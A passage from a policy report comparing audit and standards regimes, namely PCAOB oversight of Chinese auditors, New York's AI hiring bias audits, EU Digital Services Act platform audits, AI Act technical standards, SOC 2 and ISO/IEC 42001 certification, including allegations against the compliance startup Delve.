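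A year later it sanctioned another Hong Kong firm, Zhen Hui, and its managing partner over six audits. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports findings that the firm and partner gathered too little evidence when testing revenue in three of those audits. The clients were based in Hong Kong and China but incorporated in Nevada, so an investor could not have learned where the auditor worked by checking where the client was incorporated.

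American auditors can also delegate work to firms that the PCAOB does not oversee directly. In December 2025 the board sanctioned an American firm for violations that included failing to supervise an unregistered firm in China.

These cases are good evidence that the PCAOB obtained at least some of the files it needed. They cannot show that it sees everything, because inspectors may not know a file exists if nobody gives it to them. In February 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins told senators that the PCAOB's new members would examine whether access was "robust" (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). Roland described suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (*US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026).

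The threat of delisting is also awkward to use. If the PCAOB found its access incomplete, it would restart the process that could remove Chinese companies from American exchanges, and American shareholders would bear some of the cost. The board may therefore hesitate to declare a breach over a few missing documents.

Similar disputes could arise over AI audits, where the working papers might describe how a developer protects its models from theft. A government might accept a foreign auditor's conclusion but refuse to let foreign inspectors see the evidence for it.

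In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reported that he observed inspections in Shanghai and met China's chief securities regulator and a deputy finance minister in Beijing. The Chinese business news outlet Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) called the trip the first visit to mainland China by a head of the PCAOB since the agreement took effect four years earlier. The American side said it would not lower its inspection standards in China and that cooperation still depended on full access.

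## Audits required before standards existed: hiring tools in New York and online platforms in Europe

European governments varied widely in how strictly they enforced the international accounting standards, but they all had standards to enforce. New York City and the European Union have since required audits of automated systems before auditors had agreed what to test or what counted as a pass. The city's law covers software that employers use to choose among job applicants, and the EU's covers the largest online platforms and search engines.

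### A bias audit in New York

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

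The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor works out what share of each sex and each racial group it selects. If the tool gives scores, the auditor works out what share of each group scored above the median. The auditor then calculates

impact ratio = a group's rate ÷ the rate of the group that did best.

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 of the men and 39 of the women. The men's selection rate is 30% and the women's is 26%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.26 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.87.

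American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The law lets an employer keep using a tool that scores 0.4 as long as the employer publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. The auditor reports a number and need not conclude anything from it, so a New York bias audit is more like a model evaluation than a financial audit.

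New York City's rules specify what the auditor must report but give much less guidance on how to arrive at it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the hiring tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were complying (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They trained 155 Cornell University students to search as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages without applying for any jobs. They covered 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

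Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The data cannot establish whether about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software even though only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and outsiders cannot see how it makes its hiring decisions.

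An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have had an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues list seven such explanations and call the situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

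Employers also had a reason to keep a bad result private. The law's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could support a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, people who worked for audit firms said that many tools on the market scored below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits therefore probably understate how often tools fall below 0.8.

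### What the published audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every bias audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. This took six people hundreds of hours because the city kept no public list and some employers or auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Each audit contains many ratios, and 53% of the audits had at least one below 0.8, so employers did publish some unfavorable results.

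The larger problem was that the ratios often meant little, because in 83% of the audits the auditor left out applicants who had not given their race or sex. Suppose that another 50 women had applied for the job above without stating their sex. If the tool rejected them all, it advanced 39 of 200 women, and the ratio for all applicants would be 0.65 instead of the published 0.87. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.48.

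Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case assumes the missing applicants all belong to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

Auditors also disagreed about the formula. The ratio divides each group's rate by that of the best-performing group, so it should never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio that did. Auditors had generally differed over which groups could serve as the comparison. For example, if a tool advances two of the five applicants in a tiny group, that group's rate is 40%, and another group's rate of 30% gives a ratio of 0.75. If the auditor leaves out the tiny group, 30% may be the highest rate, which would make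 the ratio 1.

In 16% of the reports, the auditor used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the rules allow when there are too few records. Some auditors used scores from a random number generator. Random scores don't measure how the tool treats people, but they usually produce reassuring ratios.

Some companies made large claims for their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

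### One problem found, or seventeen

By September 2024, around 25 companies had filed audits and the city had taken no enforcement action, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It also reported that some employers had stopped using the tools. That could be good or bad, depending on whether the people making the decisions were less biased than the software they replaced.

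In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review calling the city's enforcement up to June 2025 "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarizes the main findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department waited for complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. Few complaints would have come in anyway, because applicants seldom know that software has screened them.

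The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Vague standards were not the only cause of the difference. The department had not properly applied the rules it did have, and it had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. In January 2026, DLA Piper, a law firm that sells compliance advice, told employers that they might face more investigations and higher penalties. The firm has a commercial interest in that forecast, but the department's commitments make it plausible.

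### Europe's platforms bring their own benchmarks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 37, each must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether the company follows the Act's rules on matters such as advertising, recommendations and the protection of children. The auditor also checks how it assesses and reduces "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections.

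The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets rules for these audits that are far more detailed than New York's. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, as in a financial audit, and must justify the size of any sample. The company must give the auditor access to its data, systems and premises. The auditor cannot also have been the company's consultant on complying with the Act. For each obligation the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The company must then publish the report. A summary by EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, gives the deadline as three months after the audit is completed.

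The audit criteria are the weak point, because the auditor bases them on benchmarks the company supplies and uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor chooses the tests without the company's influence. But if the company meets a benchmark that the auditor considers poor, the regulation calls for an opinion of "positive with comments". The equivalent in a financial audit would be letting a company write the rule for valuing its own assets and letting the auditor comment that the rule was too generous.

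The Commission had some justification. Much of the Act was new and nobody had settled what counted as compliance, so auditors needed a starting point, and the company knew its own systems best.

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out most of the first audits, which platforms published in late 2024. But FTI Consulting audited X (formerly Twitter) and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*. Holistic AI had also produced a fifth of the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

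The large firms' first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all cite ISAE 3000, an international standard for examining things other than past financial accounts. Auditors following it gather evidence much as they would in a financial audit. Platform auditors therefore had something like an auditing standard, but no equivalent of an accounting standard to define what a compliant platform looks like.

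### Three tests of the same rule

Article 27(3) of the Act requires platforms that give users options for how content is recommended to let them choose and change those options at any time. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked this in the first round.

| Platform | Auditor | What the auditor did | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Positive |
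| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Checked that users could easily find and change the options | Positive |
| TikTok | KPMG | Tried to establish whether the options had worked throughout the period, and could not get enough evidence | Negative |

A button that did nothing could have passed the test on Facebook. It should have failed the test on YouTube, though EY didn't report how much the recommendations changed. KPMG tried to answer the hardest question, because TikTok had changed its recommendation system repeatedly during the year, and TikTok got the worst result. The difference in results may be due entirely to the auditors, so comparing only their conclusions could mislead a reader into thinking that TikTok gave its users less control.

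KPMG's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's regulation, under which "negative" means that the auditor is reasonably sure the company broke the rule. An auditor who cannot reach that level of assurance is supposed to explain why. If auditors use the same word for a breach and for missing evidence, platforms have a reason to prefer an auditor who asks easier questions.

Solarova and colleagues examined only four reports and saw only the public versions, so the confidential annexes may describe better testing. But other comparisons suggest similar problems. *DSA Audits*, by the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory, compared how audits of eight platforms assessed the rule that platforms must let influencers declare paid content. The auditors found all eight compliant, although they had apparently interpreted the rule differently and checked compliance with varying rigour.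 Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined reports on 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified the companies' published figures.

### A common yardstick for protecting children

The criteria for auditing the rules on children have developed since the first round. Article 28(2) bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. For Facebook and Instagram, EY applied this test using the age the user had stated, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 counted as an adult. For YouTube, EY wrote that it had checked "with reasonable accuracy" that the platform sorted minors from adults, but published no accuracy figure. KPMG gave no opinion on TikTok's wider duty to protect minors because the Commission was already investigating it.

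In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. By the third round, in late 2026, most companies were comparing their practices with these guidelines, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Meta reported that it had fully integrated the guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

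Pornhub's argument may have some merit, but readers can now judge the dispute against guidelines that neither the company nor its auditor wrote. They had no such text when EY interpreted "reasonable certainty" in 2024. The guidelines do not settle whether children are any safer, and the audits do not measure it.

### Negative opinions and a change of auditor

In the first round, auditors examined 19 services, and every report except Wikipedia's contained a negative conclusion (Gjorgjiev 2026). In the second, 19 of 23 services received negative opinions. These counts overstate the failure, because a platform that meets 49 of 50 obligations still gets a negative opinion overall. KPMG (2026) put negative findings at 11% in the first round and 6% in the second, while positive findings rose from 72% to 79%.

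KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has a stake in showing that audits bring improvement. Its figures may reflect platforms fixing what the auditors criticised, learning to choose benchmarks they could meet, or both. In the United States, PCAOB inspectors could examine financial auditors' files to investigate such a question, but the DSA created no similar inspectorate for platform auditors.

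X's experience suggests that the choice of auditor matters too. FTI's first report on X was unusually critical and included negative opinions on how X managed systemic risks, which the Commission was investigating at the time. According to the DSA Observatory, EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying through an industry group to establish a more cautious norm. KPMG's silence on TikTok and minors is an example of that approach. X replaced FTI with BDO for the second round, as the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reported, while the other platforms kept their auditors.

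X may have had other reasons for the change, but any platform can do the same, and other auditors will have noticed. The Act requires the auditor to be independent but lets the company choose and pay it. It also doesn't require a committee of independent directors between managers and auditors, as American law does.

How much the Commission relies on the audits is also unclear. Its regulation describes them as one source of information among several. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) reports that the Commission and national regulators searched the first reports for the most common risks across the EU. But the Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, and FTI began its audit on 17 March 2024, according to its own report (FTI Consulting, 2024), so the audit could not have prompted the case, though it could add evidence to it.

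If auditors decline to give an opinion wherever the Commission is investigating, readers learn least from the audits about the issues that most concern regulators. The firms have good reason to be cautious, since a regulator might soon contradict them, but FTI's report shows that an auditor can still give an opinion in these cases.

### Can practice come before standards?

Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, thinks financial audits would mean little if auditors had no standard processes or definitions. American auditors worked roughly that way for decades, and in 1941 the SEC required them to follow "generally accepted" standards that the profession wrote down only later.

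The best defence of both laws is that a good standard is hard to write for work nobody has done, and few companies will pay for the work until somebody requires it. Wright and colleagues criticise Local Law 144 but grant that it created a market for auditors and a "sandbox" for trying out techniques. The Commission's regulation provides for some learning by requiring auditors to take account of earlier audits and, where relevant, published reports on similar platforms.

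Some of this learning has happened. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an auditing company, studied New York audits and published lessons for other cities and states in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). Gerchick and colleagues made ten recommendations for future laws, including a public archive, a standard format, and version numbers that show which tool the auditor tested. A legislature that requires AI audits early, as Illinois has, could easily adopt these.

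But auditing did not produce standards by itself in either place. In New York, outside researchers did much of the comparing, and the department that could have acted on the results barely read the audits. In Europe, auditors each interpreted the same vague phrases in their own way. The large firms did try to agree on a norm about matters under investigation, but it mainly protects the firms. The clearest common benchmark, on protecting children, came from the Commission.

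Writing standards too early also has drawbacks. Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid rules may fit some platforms badly and fall behind as the systems change, and Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, argue that no single method suits every platform. These concerns are a good reason to leave auditors some choice of tests, but a much weaker reason to let each company define compliance, because auditors could still use different tests to apply a shared definition of "reasonable certainty".

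On this evidence, requiring audits before standards exist is defensible if the reports are public and easy to compare, and if an authority must use their findings to set criteria. Europe meets most of these conditions, while New York met very few. Until those criteria exist, people may trust the reports more than they should.

Europe's audit requirement will soon apply to a leading AI product, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The first audited period begins four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor then has up to a year to finish, so ChatGPT's first audit report should be complete by about December 2027. OpenAI will choose the auditor, pay for the audit and supply the benchmarks.

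## European technical standards for the AI Act

OpenAI can supply the benchmarks for its own platform audit because the DSA has few detailed technical standards. For the AI Act, the EU chose a method it has used for product safety since 1985, in which the law sets general requirements and private bodies write the technical standards. The standards were late, and in July 2026, days before the first duties for "high-risk" AI systems were due to start, the EU postponed those duties by 16 months.

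### From a general requirement to a cited standard

The AI Act states its essential requirements for high-risk systems in broad terms. For example, it treats hiring software as high-risk and requires it to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but gives no number.

The Commission then asks private standards bodies to supply the detail. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023 and again in 2025, after the Act had become law. Their members are the national standards bodies of European countries. Experts at CEN and CENELEC draft a standard, outsiders can comment, and the national members vote on it.

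Once the text of a standard is finished, officials check it against the law and a list of criteria, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For example, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

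Citation creates a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements that the standard covers. National governments and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

The hiring software company can still measure accuracy in its own way and argue that the result is appropriate, but an authority might disagree. Most companies will probably prefer to follow a standard where one exists.

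### One standard cited, others still in draft

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee for AI, in June 2021. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published standards and 35 under development. The 18 include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, so the committee is less far along than that count suggests.

The first standard written to support the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. It covers the procedures, records and responsibilities that a provider of high-risk AI needs under Article 17 of the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

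EN 18286 governs how a company organises its work, and a company with excellent procedures can still build software that unfairly rejects women. The standard is closer to a rule on a pump company's internal controls than to a rule for valuing the pumps. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it claims that "This standard changes everything".

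Several standards that deal more directly with the AI system were still drafts as of the latest available dates. The entries below draw on CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) and its catalogue pages *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*.

| Subject | Standard | Status | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited, with effect from October 2026 | Published July 2026 |
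| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 | Not given |
| Logging (automatic records of what a system does) | prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026, 15 months late | May 2027 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026, eight months late | January 2027 |

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had already tried to speed up the work by asking JTC 21 to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, but those for logging and cybersecurity are now due later.

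The delay is partly due to European standard-setters working by consensus, whereas FASB decides by majority vote. The drafts also needed a lot of work. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. The committee also could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, because the Commission had judged its concept of risk too different from the Act's.

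### The postponement of July 2026

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and law enforcement, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

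The lawmakers blamed the late standards, but also late guidance and governments' slowness in setting up national authorities. They feared that companies would face much higher costs and that countries would interpret the rules differently. In the first DSA audits, auditors interpreted the same vague phrases differently, which suggests that the second fear was reasonable.

The Act always allowed companies to show compliance without following the standards. The postponement lasts longer than 16 months for some systems. A company that has put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can generally keep selling that system without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027.

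The new dates leave little time to spare. The Commission's citation of EN 18286 took effect about three months after the standard was adopted. If the logging standard appears in May 2027 and the Commission cites it as quickly, the citation will take effect around September, three months before some companies must comply. The deadlines are fixed, so if the drafts are delayed again, lawmakers will have to postpone the duties a second time or let them start without standards.

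### Who examines the system

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the provider can often do this itself.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring software and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied cited standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
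| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body |

The hiring software company therefore checks its own product, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. No outsider examines the software, so this is not an audit. New York requires an independent auditor for similar software, but only to calculate a few ratios. The EU's rules cover far more of the system, but regulators rely on the company's own declaration until an authority investigates.

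When a standard for biometric systems is missing, a company that would have assessed its own system has to use an independent notified body instead. The shortage of standards therefore increases demand for outside assessors.

Each country has a notifying authority that approves and monitors notified bodies. It can leave the assessment and monitoring to the national accreditation body, which also checks laboratories and other certifiers. A notified body may assess only the types of AI for which the authority has designated it. These entry requirements are stricter than those New York or the DSA sets for auditors, but the provider still chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

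It is unclear how many bodies countries have designated under the AI Act. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, the Omnibus lets existing notified bodies for products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products under certain conditions, which suggests that lawmakers expected too few designations. It also lets some of these bodies use a single application for both kinds of approval.

The 18 months end in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin. A body without its AI designation by then would apparently have to stop work when manufacturers most need it.

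### Industry experts and fundamental rights

A standard for hiring software may have to specify how to measure bias and how much of it a company may tolerate, which is partly a question about fundamental rights. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards, and that the public could not find out whom its experts worked for.

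The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It also cited a questionnaire in which more than half of the committee's experts came from civil society groups, public authorities or academia, or were independent. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on quality and risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. The EU funds both, along with consumer and environmental groups that follow the work.

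These safeguards are real, but the headcount is weak evidence of influence. The Commission holds no official statistics on the experts' interests. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations. A category such as "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to name their clients. A large company can also afford to send people to every meeting for years.

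The Commission can refuse a standard. Seven of its officials also observe the committee that drafts the standards, and they can warn it early about a conflict with the law. But the Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. If the Act asks only for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, several thresholds might satisfy it, and the committee would choose among them.

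The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. Her decision concerns how the Commission did its job and does not settle whether private committees should make such choices at all.

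### Paying to read the rules

National standards bodies own rights in standards and sell them. Germany's DIN listed its draft of EN 18286 from €149.80 while inviting comments on it in early 2026, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This is a small expense for a company but could deter a job applicant who wants to know what rules the hiring software followed.

In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had brought the case, and the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards they had requested. At a hearing summarised by the EU's economic and social committee (EESC, 2026), Commission official Guillaume Roty said more broadly that standards should be "public, free, and accessible".

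*CEN and CENELEC's response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025) supported letting people read harmonised standards free of charge while the standards bodies keep the copyright. Free access could still reduce the national bodies' sales. FASB risks less by giving its standards away, because American companies must pay a fee that supports it.

The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, so the ruling gives no one a right to see drafts, minutes or lists of participants. It also says it must refuse requests for such documents where disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public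 interest extends to documents about the drafting process.

The Commission's distinction makes sense legally, since a draft binds nobody. But people can influence a standard most easily while it is a draft, and the main choices have been made by the time they have a right to read it. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a new standardisation law with further transparency and inclusiveness requirements. Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal.

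### If the committee fails

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate work. Following these specifications also gives a presumption of conformity. The SEC has a similar power over American accounting standards but has rarely used it.

In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to use the power for AI, although it was worried about the delay. It preferred to support the committee and fill gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Guidance is quicker to produce but does not carry the same presumption.

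Common specifications would make a public authority openly responsible for choices about rights, and the Commission could publish them free of charge. But its officials may know less than the committee about how companies build and test AI. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), also warned that extending their use before the wider reform could fragment the system, and that copyright problems remained unresolved.

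A fallback power can be useful as a threat even if nobody uses it. Here the threat has been weak, because when the standards were late, lawmakers postponed the deadline and the Commission left the drafting with the standards bodies.

### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Instead of harmonised standards, developers can follow a code of practice that independent experts drafted after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups.

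The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model in addition to their own tests, and to give the outsiders adequate access, information and time. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed. It may also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. While good evaluators are scarce, this second exception could let many models go without outside evaluation.

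Outside evaluators test the model and report their findings, but the EU's GPAI Code of Practice does not require them to give an opinion on whether the developer has complied with it. The developer selects these evaluators, who, unlike notified bodies, do not need accreditation from a public authority. A separate commitment requires the developer to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing, owning and monitoring risks, and for "risk assurance", according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

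Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate its compliance by other means. The Commission has endorsed the code, and developers can rely on it to show that they meet the Act's obligations. Under the Omnibus, however, such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve them through a formal implementing act. A company that follows EN 18286 therefore has firmer legal protection than a developer that follows the code.

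## Private AI standards driven by customers and insurers

EN 18286 matters to companies because the AI Act gives it legal effect, but other standards have spread because customers ask for them. A bank that wants to keep records on a software company's servers will often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines how the software company protects customer data. No general law requires the report, but a software company without one may lose the sale.

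### Inside a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the SOC 2 criteria. They cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

Suppose a software company promises to close a departing employee's account within a day. For a "Type I" report, the accountant judges whether the company has a suitable procedure for this on a given date. For a "Type II" report, the accountant also tests whether the procedure worked over several months, for instance by picking 25 people who left and checking when the company closed their accounts.

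In a SOC 2 audit, the company chooses much of what the accountant examines. Security is compulsory, but the other four subjects are optional, and the company decides which products to include and designs its own controls. A software company can leave a product out of its SOC 2 report, whereas a pump manufacturer can't leave a warehouse out of its financial accounts because the stock there is rusty. A buyer will notice the missing product only by reading the report's description of the system.

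Criteria written for ordinary software do not fit AI well. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new "points of focus" on topics such as prompt manipulation, in which someone tricks a model with crafted instructions, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data it learns from. If the AICPA approves them, the new criteria will apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027. Points of focus guide an auditor's judgement and are not separate requirements, so the change may be smaller than the list of topics suggests. The AICPA is also revising its criteria for how companies describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

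The PCAOB does not inspect SOC 2 work. The accountants who do this work hold state licences, and their firms review one another, much as the firms that audited listed companies did before Enron.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that sold compliance software, of helping hundreds of companies obtain reports without real testing. The writer alleged that Delve made up evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that audit firms then rubber-stamped the reports (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026).

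Much of the evidence came from a publicly accessible spreadsheet that linked to confidential draft reports. According to *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found conclusions written in advance. Some customers had paid only $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included a Type II report and other certificates, far less than established auditors charge.

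Inc. reported that Delve disputed the claims and said the reports looked alike because they used standard industry templates. Auditors reuse standard wording, so similar language is weak evidence of fraud. Templates explain finished test results less well, unless someone had already done the tests. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified the allegations but thought them specific enough to take seriously.

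RISCPoint, another vendor, compared the SOC 2 market to Arthur Andersen in its press release *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026). The comparison fits in one respect, because Andersen judged accounting that it had helped to design, and Delve allegedly supplied both the evidence and the audit conclusions. An audit firm that gets its clients from a software platform also has a reason to please the platform's owner, even if it never speaks to the clients' managers.

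Secrecy made the alleged scheme harder to spot. A company's SOC 2 report usually goes only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, so a bank that received one of the 494 reports had no way of knowing that hundreds of others looked nearly the same. New York's bias audits, by contrast, are public, so researchers could collect 116 of them and find their common flaws.

The bank may also be held liable. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for flawed certificates may fall on the companies that relied on them.

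### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The EU did not adopt it for the AI Act, but a company can still get certified to it to satisfy customers.

Suppose the hiring software company wants one. It first sets the scope, which might be its candidate-ranking product and the team that builds it. It then writes an AI policy, assesses the risks and the possible effects on applicants, and records which of the standard's controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest. Its staff carry out an internal audit, and its managers review the results.

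An outside certifier then audits the company in two stages. It first reads the documents and decides whether the company is ready for the second stage. It then interviews staff and samples records to check whether staff do what the documents describe. If the policy calls for a bias test before each release, the certifier might pick three releases and ask for the results. The company must correct any serious failing before it gets the certificate, which normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a smaller "surveillance" audit and repeats the full assessment before renewing the certificate.

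None of this sets a limit on bias. The company could measure an impact ratio of 0.65 for women, accept it, record its reasons and still satisfy the standard. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* makes a similar point about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. An ISO 42001 audit checks policies and processes well, but a buyer can't tell from the certificate whether an agent behaves safely when someone puts it under pressure.

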